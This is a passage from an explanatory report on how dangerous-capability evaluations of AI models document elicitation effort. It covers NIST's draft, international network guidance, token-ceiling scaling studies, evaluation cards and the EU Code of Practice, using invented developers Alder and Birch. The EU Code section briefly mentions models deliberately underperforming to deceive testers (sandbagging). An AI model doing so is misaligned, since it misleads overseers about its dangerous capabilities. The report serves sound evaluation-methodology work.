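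The reporting part has three practices. Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), its main advice is to give a confidence interval or standard error with each score. Practice 3.2 covers sharing an evaluation's details and data. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes two of its recommendations: evaluators should consider publishing results for each test item as well as the total, and releasing transcripts, which the draft calls an emerging practice. Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should qualify their claims and not extend a result beyond what the benchmark measured.

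The draft covers elicitation earlier, under evaluation design, and calls it performance optimisation. It also covers scaffolds and limits on tokens, time and cost for agents, as The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes with approval. The Princeton researchers mention the draft's emphasis on documenting evaluation settings. These provisions concern the configuration testers used and the limits they placed on the model. Neither NIST's summary nor the comments mention any request to report how many configurations testers tried or how much time they spent.

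A reader would learn more about elicitation effort from transcripts than from anything else in the draft. An outsider with the transcripts of Alder's 60 failed tasks could sort the failures as METR recommends. If a quarter of them ended with an unchecked answer and most of the token budget unused, the outsider would know that the elicitation had been thin, even without a figure for hours. However, transcripts from tests of hacking or biology may contain dangerous material.

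NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and did not plan to publish them, but some organisations released their own. The Princeton researchers based theirs on a study of 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. They found that an agent often gets different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions, and that rewording a request can make it fail. They want evaluators to run each task several times and report how the score changes under small variations in the prompt. This is the closest any of these comments comes to asking about elicitation, because if a score varies widely with the wording of the prompt, a better wording than the testers' may well exist.

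The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups also signed, is mainly a request for discrimination tests. It also describes the alliance's own tests of how language models recommend houses, in which people checking the raw data by hand found faults in the prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. METR would call those spurious failures.

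The Box Commons, which wants independent certification of AI agents, asks NIST to discuss how the practices apply when a certifier relies on the results. It argues that certifiers need a chain of custody for the evaluation's materials, which would presumably include some kind of log. None of the three commenters asks for a record of the search.

The January draft still had no final version in July 2026, when the international network of government institutes completed its own guidance and cited the draft.

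### The international network: logging every change

The network includes government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The full document followed in July at a meeting in Seoul.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to requiring a complete record of the search. It tells evaluators to record every change they make while tuning, the reason for it, and its effect on the score. Evaluators should also keep clear records of the settings they tried, the settings they discarded, and why they chose the final ones. Birch's table has a column for almost all of these items.

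Evaluators should also label the log of each run as debugging, tuning or the final test. A reviewer could then count the tuning runs to get a rough idea of the effort, even though the network does not ask for a total, and could see whether the evaluators had run the final test once or five times. If they had run it five times with different prompts and reported the best result, the published score would be too high.

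The network lets evaluators use a language model to search for better prompts, and its logging rule makes no exception for such searches. An automated search might try thousands of wordings overnight. Software could easily log every wording and its score, but the column for reasons would be empty, and a report of "4,000 configurations tried" would represent much less work than Birch's sixty.

Tuning also affects comparisons between models. The network wants every model scored the same way but accepts that prompts and settings may need to differ when the goal is to find out what each model can do. A comparison is then fair only if each model got a similar amount of tuning. *questionable practices ml*, an online catalogue of dubious methods in machine learning, applies the same standard to comparisons of new methods with older ones, and adds that a "similar amount" is hard to define. A log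 of what was tried gives readers at least some basis for judging whether the amounts were similar.

The network limits its guidance to existing tests that other people wrote and software can grade. It leaves out agent evaluations, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to NIST's draft and METR's example protocol for scaffolds. This omission matters because some of the largest known effects of elicitation, such as the jump from 42 to 78 percent on CORE-Bench Hard, come from agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

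The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results. The network explains that a log lets others judge whether the final test was "fair", but not how to judge this. A reader who learns that evaluators discarded fifty-nine settings must decide alone how much more to trust a low score.

### What it costs to keep the evaluation set separate

The network calls tuning on the same questions that supply the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To prevent it, evaluators should divide the test items into three sets with nothing in common:

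- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, which they study by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 percent of the items, on which they compare prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 percent, which they leave alone until the tuning is over.

They should also document how they allocated the items and why.

This makes the final score less precise. If a model has a true success rate of p and testers score it once on each of n items, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 items and 10 points with 25. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 40 to 60 percent with 100 items and from 30 to 70 percent with 25.

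| Total items | Exploratory | Tuning | Evaluation | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 70 | 25 | 10 points |
| 400 | 5 | 295 | 100 | 5 points |
| 2,000 | 5 | 195 | 1,800 | 1.2 points |

In the invented example, Birch avoided this problem because it had a separate supply of practice tasks. Suppose instead that it has only the 100 hacking tasks and divides them as in the first row. If its model solves 10 of the 25 evaluation tasks, the score is still 40 percent, but the interval is about 21 to 59 percent, which includes the 50 percent threshold. Alder, which tried three prompts on all 100 tasks and reported the best result, has an interval of about 30 to just under 50 percent. A reader who compared only the intervals would have more confidence in Alder's low score, although Birch did far more work and used a sounder method.

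Under METR's example protocol, testers who need to show that a model is below a threshold must repeat all the tasks until the 95 percent interval lies below it, with a correction for stopping early. Otherwise, they must treat the model as above the threshold. Repeating the same 25 tasks averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't correct for the possibility that those tasks were unusually hard or easy.

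In a footnote, the network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. It explains that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is typically what matters, so evaluators with a very large test need not use 70 percent of it for tuning. In the last row of the table, the tuning set has 195 items, nearly three times as many as in the first row, yet 1,800 items remain for the final score.

The tuning set also has to be reasonably large, because scores on a small one are noisy. On 70 items, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 6 points. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives a similar example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of the same 100 questions correctly. The interval for the lower score runs from 74 to 89 percent, which includes the higher score, so the gap may be due to chance. The same applies to two rows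 of a search record. Birch dropped the second copy of the model after the score went from 35 to 33 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. If a record omits the number of items and runs behind each score, readers can mistake chance differences for real ones.

The footnote sets no minimum for the evaluation set, where having too few items most weakens a claim that a model lacks some ability. Elsewhere the network recommends a power analysis where possible, which calculates how many items testers need to detect a difference of a given size. For a developer trying to show that its model is below a threshold, that calculation is a better guide than the percentages.

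### Who gets to see the record

The four documents differ in what testers must write down, and even more in who is supposed to read it.

| Source | What testers record | Who sees it | Totals of time or configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The reason for each remaining failure, warning signs, two declarations | A third party can review it; METR does not require publication | Not required |
| AISI | Techniques that worked and techniques that did not | Colleagues inside AISI | None mentioned |
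| NIST draft | Settings, with item-level results and transcripts encouraged | Readers of the evaluation, if the evaluator chooses to share | None mentioned |
| International network | Every change, including discarded settings | "Others", whom the network does not identify | Not required, though a reader could count labelled runs |

The most complete records are those that testers have to keep but not publish. AISI collects negative results for its own staff. The network expects its logs to help others judge a test, but it doesn't ask evaluators to publish them.

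The post from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. It asks them to state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflict of interest. The settings include the model version, the temperature and the prompts, in enough detail for others to repeat the test or relate it to their own use. The post doesn't ask for the settings that evaluators tried and rejected, or for any measure of effort.

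Its scheme for sensitive material would still suit a record of the search. The post recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. Evaluators should withhold dangerous test questions, methods for getting past safeguards, and a large share of any test set that future models might train on. They should still describe in general terms whatever they withhold.

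Birch could divide its table along those lines. It could publish the number of configurations, the type of each change and the score after it, since these would be of little use to an attacker. It could send a government institute the exact prompts, the tool for reading compiled programs and any jailbreaks. Birch might also want to keep its best scaffold from competitors, but the Canadian post doesn't address commercial secrets. Its reasons for withholding details are to prevent misuse and to avoid contaminating test data.

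The network wrote its guidance, including its rule on discarded settings, for outside evaluators, but readers most need logs from developers. Outside evaluators often have little time or money, and the network leaves open which practices they should put first when they cannot follow them all. Developers usually have more staff, more computing power and longer access to the model, and they publish most of the low scores on which safety claims rest.

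## Compute, tokens and runs: academic checklists and evaluation cards

A log like Birch's shows how many configurations a team tried, but not how much computing power it used on them. When a report gives a figure for computing power, it can mean any of three quantities:

- the resource ceiling on each task
- the amount that the model used in the final runs, which produced the published score
- the amount that testers used while searching for a configuration, before the final runs.

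Suppose Alder's and Birch's models both used an average of 0.9 million tokens per task in the test of 100 hacking tasks. In its search, Alder tested two prompts on all 100 tasks and rejected both. Birch tested sixty configurations on 100 practice tasks.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling per task | 2 million tokens | 2 million tokens |
| Used in the final run | 90 million tokens | 90 million tokens |
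| Used in the search | 180 million tokens | 5.4 billion tokens |

Birch used thirty times as many tokens as Alder in its search, but a reader who saw only the ceiling or the final run would think the two tests were alike. Conversely, Birch could truthfully report using over 5 billion tokens on the evaluation, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had ample tokens for each task.

Reports also differ in which tokens they count. An agent usually sends the model the whole history of the task with every request, so the same text counts as input many times. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a run of 153 requests in which that history grew to 164,000 tokens, although the median request contained 2,900 tokens of new material and the model wrote a few hundred in reply. A limit of 2 million tokens would allow about twelve requests of the largest size if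 it covers all tokens, but thousands if it covers only what the model writes.

Some evaluators state the limit in turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result) or in hours. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, had to convert published limits into total tokens to compare them. For example, a limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million tokens. The paper is itself inconsistent about the usual limit on one test, giving it as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another.

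### Checklists for machine learning papers

Academic researchers ran into the problem of unreported searches earlier, while training models. Before training a model, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each error. They often train many versions with different settings, compare them on a validation set (the counterpart of a tuning set), and publish the test score of the best one. A team with more computers can train more versions, so its method may look better only because the team tried more settings.

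In 2019 the NeurIPS conference made a reproducibility checklist part of paper submission. Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe it as one of three measures, along with a policy on submitting code and a community challenge to reproduce published results. The same year, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a checklist that built on it. For any experiment with a hyperparameter search, they ask researchers to report:

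- the range of values they searched for each setting
- the settings of the best model
- the number of tries
- how they chose which settings to try, and how they picked the winner
- how the expected score depends on the number of tries.

They also ask for the hardware and the average running time. A reader can multiply that time by the number of tries to get the search's total computing time on that hardware. In one of their experiments, 50 tries at 39 seconds each took about 33 minutes.

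Dodge and colleagues checked fifty randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing. Of these, 74 percent reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10 percent gave the number of tries and 8 percent the range searched. A developer who describes only the winning configuration in a model report omits the same information.

### The expected best of several tries

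Dodge and colleagues also worked out how much a score owes to the number of tries. Let V be the score of one randomly chosen configuration. The best of n tries is v or lower only if all n tries are, and the chance of that is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that the best is below v leaves the chance that it is exactly v. Multiplying each possible score by its chance and adding up the results gives the expected best score:

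E[max] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

If a randomly chosen prompt is equally likely to give a model a score of 30, 35, 40 or 45 percent, the better of two tries will be 45 percent with probability 1 − (3/4)², or about 0.44.

| Tries | Best is 30 | Best is 35 | Best is 40 | Best is 45 | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 2 | 6% | 19% | 31% | 44% | 40.6 |
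| 4 | under 1% | 6% | 25% | 68% | 43.1 |

On average, a developer that tries four prompts will report a score 5.6 points higher than one that tries a single prompt on the same model. Each extra prompt adds less than the one before because the expected best score can't exceed 45.

The 5.6-point gain is genuine elicitation if some prompts suit the model better, in which case the best-scoring prompt should also do better on new questions. If the prompts are equally good and their scores differ by luck, the gain will disappear on a separate evaluation set. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018), an earlier study of the same problem, found that more tries raised the expected test score when validation scores predicted test scores well. It concludes that different teams' best results are not directly comparable.

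The number of tries can also change which method looks better. Dodge and colleagues compared a simple statistical method, logistic regression, with a neural network on classifying sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten tries, and the neural network with more. They conclude from such cases that if a model with a small search beats one with a large search, more searching for the model with the small search will not reverse the result. If the model with the large search wins, the reason could be the model, the search, or both.

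They also used the method to estimate how much searching other researchers had done but not reported. To match the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model, they needed about 55 tries, or 18 days on one graphics processor. Anyone with the model's design and training data could repeat that estimate, but outsiders would find it much harder to make one for a dangerous capability test, because they often have neither the questions nor a version of the model without safeguards.

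The formula has two weaknesses when applied to elicitation. It assumes that every try is an independent random draw, which would suit software that samples prompt wordings at random. Birch's engineers read the failures from each configuration and designed the next to fix them, so their sixty tries were not independent, and a curve of expected scores would misrepresent the search. Dodge and colleagues regard this kind of manual search as the hardest to reproduce. They also point out that people's past experience with a popular method narrows the search before it begins, and that this effect is hard to measure. A developer that uses a well-known public scaffold benefits from all the tries that went into building it, even if it makes only three tries itself.

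The other weakness is that the estimate is too low on average when researchers apply the formula to a sample of their own results, as Tang, Lee and colleagues proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020). Suppose that 30, 35, 40 and 45 are a sample of the scores a team could have got. The formula treats them as the only possible scores and allows the same one to come up twice in two tries. Tang and colleagues instead average the best score over every pair of different results, which gives 41.7 for two tries instead of 40.6. For four tries, their method gives 45 instead of 43.1. In one of their simulations, the bias was large enough to put the wrong model first. In a safety test, the bias would be in the dangerous direction, because it would make the model look weaker than it is.

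### Why one ceiling gives one point on a curve

The ceiling on tokens or turns affects the score more directly than the search does. The best-known evidence for hacking tasks comes from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the security company Irregular in March 2026. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far above the usual limits. Both also gave the models a way to keep track of a history too long for their context.

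Recent models benefited more than older ones from token limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

AISI illustrates the risk with a model that scores 5 percent at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million. If each doubling of the token limit adds the same number of percentage points, this model would score about 12 percent at 5 million tokens, 17.5 percent at 10 million and 25 percent at 25 million. Five developers could each test it at a different one of these limits and publish different scores, all of them accurate. If the threshold for stricter safeguards were 20 percent, three would report a score below it and two a score above it.

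With the 50-million-token ceiling, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so most attempts must have ended well short of the ceiling or used cheap tokens. Testing 71 tasks five times each at $10 would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI acknowledges that the study covered only hacking, could not measure how much of the gain came from the scaffold, and had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely. Even so, the effect was large enough that AISI wants evaluators to state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from a tight limit.

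McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, later tested six models in other fields. They compared results at the typical published limit for each test with results at a much higher one.

| Test | Typical ceiling | Higher ceiling | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
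| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs the software told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. A report should therefore state the number of submissions and whether the models received feedback, along with the token ceiling, since two developers with the same 5-million-token ceiling could be running quite different tests.

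More tokens do not always help, even for hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports a joint testing exercise, describes a model that hit its token limit on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. A much higher limit made almost no difference to its success rate. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Cybench scores did rise with spending, but on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, a Claude Opus 4.8 run got the best result and cost less than some of its rivals. Hitting the token limit is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the model would have succeeded with a higher one.

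One way to judge a token ceiling is to compare it with the length of the task. In a later analysis, AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one, though with considerable variation. By this estimate, Birch's 2 million tokens would be about the minimum for an hour-long task, and a failure on a day-long task with that ceiling would be very weak evidence about the model. In the same analysis, the longest tasks that the strongest models could complete 80 percent of the time were ones that take a person roughly 2 hours when the ceiling was 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours when it was 50 million.

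#### Getting the whole curve from one set of runs

A developer that has tested a model at a high token ceiling can report its score at every lower ceiling without running anything again. The software looks up how many tokens each successful attempt had used when the model first reached the answer. The score at a ceiling of 10 million tokens is then the share of attempts that succeeded within that limit. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way, and *Beyond Success Rate* recommends it for comparing budgets because the model, tasks and attempts are identical.

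The curve can't show what would happen above the highest ceiling, but its slope suggests whether the score would keep rising. McFadyen and colleagues convert the gain from the last doubling into points per tenfold increase in tokens, and describe anything under 1 point as weak remaining growth. For the model that rises from 5 to 30 percent, the last doubling adds about 5.4 points, or about 18 per tenfold increase, so its 30 percent would be far from a limit. On AISI's 71 hacking tasks, all ten models they tested were still gaining more than 1 point per tenfold increase at 50 million tokens. A developer could report this slope next to its score in a single line.

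A model told it has few tokens left might work differently, so a limit that the software applies after a run may not give the same results as one enforced during it. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, telling agents after each step how many tokens they had left did not significantly change their results (12 passes in 16 runs against 14 in 24), though the samples were small.

The same study gives a reason to report the token limit that the software enforced. On two tasks, agents with a limit of 115,000 output tokens passed one run in eight. The researchers then doubled the enforced limit but left the old figure in the prompt, and the agents passed four runs out of four. A report that copied the limit from the prompt would have given half the actual figure.

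### Plans and cards

Since 2025, several groups have proposed general formats for planning or reporting evaluations. None focuses on elicitation, but some of them touch on it.

In 2025, the research institute RAND published recommendations by Paskov and colleagues for rigorous evaluations. According to *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, they cover uplift studies, benchmarks and evaluations in general, and recommend pre-registration as the gold standard at the design stage. Pre-registration means filing a time-stamped plan before collecting data. Medical researchers use it to discourage running many analyses and publishing the flattering ones. *PREP-Eval*, which Paskov co-wrote, grew partly from the complaint that the RAND recommendations and similar works give few details on how to pre-register an AI evaluation.

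PREP-Eval has six phases, from setting goals to reviewing the finished evaluation, and several of its steps are relevant to elicitation. Testers list their resources at the start, and their project plan may include a timeline and the resources required. They pre-register the plan, then run pilot tests and document any changes that follow. In the final report, they explain every departure from the plan.

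Birch could not have pre-registered its sixty configurations, since most were responses to failures it had not yet seen. It could have registered a budget of 6 billion tokens for the search and a rule to stop after three weeks without a gain. If it had then stopped after one week because of a release date, its final report would have had to explain why. Carro and colleagues allow testers to keep both the pre-registration and the final report private, which weakens the protocol because the public may see neither.

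*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, November 2025) reviews 68 papers on reporting problems and proposes a one-page summary card that pairs each score with a benchmark, a metric and a prompting method. Its card for the open model OLMo 2 gives a score of 85.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt. A reader can see how the developer prompted the model for that score, but not whether it also tried four examples or sixteen. The printed cards have no column for tokens, runs or rejected settings, although a developer could mention them in the footnotes. This fits the paper's aims of making cards easy to write and not requiring evaluations that would burden developers with computing costs. But a developer that has already searched over settings could report the size of that search in one more column.

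### What a database of 102,000 results contains

The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website, built in June 2026, that instead gathers existing results and flags what is missing from each. The site covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results according to the abstract, or 101,955 results according to the main text.

One of its checks is whether a reader has the minimum settings needed to rerun a test. For ordinary tests, these are the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. Tests of agents also need the scaffold, evaluation plan and run limits. Reuel and colleagues grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

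| Missing setting | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| At least one required setting | 96.5% |
| Maximum tokens | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan (agent tests only) | 100% |
| Limits on the run (agent tests only) | 100% |

Across 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included an average of 16.6 percent of them.

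These figures probably overstate how often evaluators fail to publish their settings, because they cover only what reached the database, which draws on leaderboards, volunteer contributions and files from evaluation software. A limit that a developer states in the text of a long model report, or in a chart caption, counts only if someone has entered it. AISI, for instance, puts its ceiling of 2.5 million tokens in the caption of its chart of hacking ability. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps belong to the public record and would show up on any site with the same sources. That is partly true, and a limit that software can't find is not much use for comparing thousands of results, but a careful reader of the original reports would find more than 0 percent disclosed.

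The gaps matter because scores for the same model often disagree. Three organisations' published scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent. Several organisations reported the same measure for the same model in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5 percent of the scale in 94 of them. Some of those differences may come from errors in the database, since its software matched benchmark names correctly only 77.4 percent of the time in a manual check. Where the match is right, a reader without the settings can't tell whether one tester elicited the model better or just gave it more tokens.

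None of the required settings concerns the search. Reuel and colleagues leave out decisions made during the evaluation process, such as pilot runs, because they expect few published sources to mention them. They hope to link their site later to PREP-Eval plans and to Audit Cards, a format that Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025 for documenting audits of AI systems. According to their comparison of formats, Audit Cards, EvalCards and STREAM each provide part of a reporting framework, but none provides a standard format for the data from test runs.

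### What software can fill in

Reuel and colleagues collect information automatically because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand. Their run data come from a shared database, Every Eval Ever, which has converters for three common evaluation programs: HELM, lm-eval-harness and AISI's Inspect AI. Programs like these can record many settings as they run, so a developer could supply much of what a reader needs with almost no extra work.

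| Item | Can software supply it? |
|---|---|
| Ceiling, temperature and scaffold version | Yes, from the settings of the run |
| Tokens used and number of attempts in the final runs | Yes, from the logs |
| Score at every lower ceiling | Yes, from the logs of finished attempts |
| Share of failures that ended at the ceiling | Yes, from the logs |
| Tokens used in the search | Only if testers log and label every trial |
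| Reasons for rejecting a configuration | No |
| Reasons for departing from a registered plan | No |
| Earlier work by others on a borrowed scaffold or prompt | No |

The resource ceiling and the final runs are easy to report, so a developer can't cite the effort involved as a reason to omit them. STREAM already lists resource ceilings among the items needed for full credit.

The search is harder to count because testers don't do all of it in one place. An engineer may try a prompt in a chat window, a second team may test a scaffold on its own system, and someone may delete the results of a failed idea. If Birch's engineers had tried twenty of their sixty configurations outside the logging software, the logs would show only forty. A reader would then underestimate Birch's effort, which is unfair to Birch but does little harm. It is more serious if a developer tries forty prompts on the questions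 it later scores and logs only the winner. The log would show one try, and the reader would have no reason to suspect that the score was the best of forty.

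## Time, staff and expertise: the EU Code and the Frontier Model Forum

Evaluation software can log every token, but it can't record who chose the configurations or how skilled they were. The human side of elicitation effort consists of calendar time, person-hours, the testers' skills, and the engineering support available to them. Reporting one of these without the others can mislead.

### Five hundred hours by novices and by specialists

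Suppose Alder and Birch each report 500 person-hours of elicitation on the test of 100 hacking tasks, and a score of 50 percent still triggers stricter safeguards. This time Alder assigns 50 hours each to ten new graduates, none of whom has worked in computer security or built a scaffold. Birch assigns 250 hours each to a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, and an engineer who built the scaffolds for Birch's last three models.

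Alder's graduates can reword prompts and install a public scaffold, but when an attack fails, they may not notice that the model found the right weakness and then ran the wrong version of a tool. Birch's penetration tester would probably spot that in minutes, and the engineer could fix it the same day. The same total of hours therefore supports different conclusions, even though both companies count their hours honestly.

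| Result | After 500 hours by novices | After 500 hours by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score below the threshold | Amateurs would probably fall short too, but a skilled team might not | A skilled team with similar resources would probably fall short, and so would amateurs |
| Score above the threshold | Many people could get this performance | A skilled team could get it, but amateurs might not |

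If amateurs are the main worry, Alder's low score is useful evidence, because ten amateurs tried and failed. But it could quickly go out of date if one skilled person posts a better scaffold online for others to use. Similarly, the 2,080 person-hours in STREAM's sample answer mean little unless readers know how experienced the researchers were.

Calendar time matters because elicitation happens in rounds. Birch's pair needs about six weeks to work its 500 hours, while Alder's ten graduates finish in just over six days. If one run of the test takes a day, Birch can run it, read the failures and change the configuration about thirty times. Alder can do this about six times, though with more ideas in each round.

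Engineering support affects how much of the 500 hours goes into elicitation. If the test environment keeps crashing and no one else can fix it, Birch's engineer might spend 200 of those hours on repairs. With a support team on call, nearly all 500 would go into improving the model's performance.

### What the EU Code requires of testers

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models because of what it calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) to show how they meet these duties. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter contains the rules on testing.

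Signatories must use elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond the best practice that developers already accept. The techniques must minimise under-elicitation. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Beyond that, signatories must meet two minimum conditions:

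- match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the relevant scenario
- match the way people will use the model, including the scaffolds and tools in products that the developer plans or knows of.

Under these rules, Alder couldn't defend its graduates' work by arguing that the likely attackers are novices too, because the duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation applies whoever the attackers are. A recital, which guides interpretation of the rules, allows a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

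The Code gives no figures for what a likely misuser could do, but its rules on protecting models from theft include some for attackers. Developers must plan for "non-state" attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Ten people working full time for three months would put in about 5,200 hours. If such a group stole a model and then put the same effort into eliciting it, that would be about ten times the effort Alder and Birch report. A developer could use this definition as a benchmark for its own elicitation, although Samwald and colleagues use it only for security.

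Appendix 3.4 covers the testers themselves. An evaluation team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code lists three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

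Any one of the three is enough as an indication, though Alder's ten graduates would struggle to show any of them. None directly measures skill at elicitation. A virologist with a PhD may never have written a prompt, which is presumably why the team as a whole must also have technical expertise.

Teams must also receive adequate model access, information (such as past results), computing budgets, staffing and engineering support. The computing budget must cover long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The engineering support must include checking results for software bugs and refusals that lower the score, which METR would class as spurious failures.

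#### Twenty business days

Under the Code, signatories must give teams enough time to design or adapt evaluations, debug them, run them and analyse the results, but there is no fixed minimum. As an example, Samwald and colleagues say that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. A developer that allows ten days would not automatically be in breach, but would have to explain why its case is unusual.

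The Code's 20 business days are about as long as the month METR hopes its full elicitation procedure will take. But the Code's period covers the whole evaluation, so a team could spend 15 days building the test and five on elicitation. The Code also sets no team size, so 20 eight-hour days could mean 160 hours of work by one tester or 1,600 by ten.

### What goes into the Model Report and who reads it

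Signatories to the EU Code must write a Safety and Security Model Report, mainly for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The Code's rules on what a developer must provide to its testers differ in places from its rules on what the developer must record about them.

| Item | What the developer must provide | What the Model Report must contain |
|---|---|---|
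| Elicitation | At least state-of-the-art techniques | A description of how the developer elicited the model |
| Time | Enough for the evaluation, such as 20 business days | A description of resources, with no figure required |
| Staff, engineering and compute | Adequate amounts | The same description, with no figures required |
| Internal team's expertise | Technical and domain expertise | No explicit requirement |
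| Outside evaluators' expertise | Significant domain expertise and evaluation experience | The reasons for choosing the evaluator, based on the qualification criteria |
| Discarded configurations | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement |

Time and staffing belong in the Model Report because the developer must describe the access and "other resources" that its internal teams received. This makes the Code stronger on effort than STREAM, but the Code requires only a "description". Birch might write that four engineers worked for two months, while Alder might write that its team had adequate time and staff. Both statements describe resources, so the AI Office would have to ask Alder for more detail.

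It has some means of checking. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the developer must supply more on request. Suppose Alder's model fails 60 of the 100 hacking tasks, and 15 of these are spurious failures. If the AI Office receives the complete records of five tasks chosen at random, the chance that all five miss the spurious failures is

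(85 × 84 × 83 × 82 × 81) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.44

so the office has a 56 percent chance of seeing at least one. With twenty samples, the chance is about 97 percent. Someone at the office would still need enough expertise to recognise the failure.

Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after release, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must be able to show their key decisions in assessing risk. A log like Birch's would arguably fall under these rules, although the Code doesn't mention rejected configurations.

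The AI Office gets the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the office believes that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it supplies an interim version straight away. The interim version must justify the release, but it doesn't have to describe the elicitation. The AI Office could therefore know for three weeks that a low score supports the decision to release without knowing how the developer got that score.

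The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but the Code doesn't list elicitation or resources among its contents. Signatories need not publish a summary for a model they judge to be at least as safe as an earlier model that already counts as safe. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier one on light benchmarks. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement errors in this comparison, which is wise because weak elicitation can also lower a score.

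#### Enforcement in late 2026

The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them by requesting information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls begin a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). By late 2026, the AI Office can use these powers to investigate whether Alder's staffing is "adequate". Developers don't have to sign the Code, and signing it is not conclusive proof that they comply with the Act.

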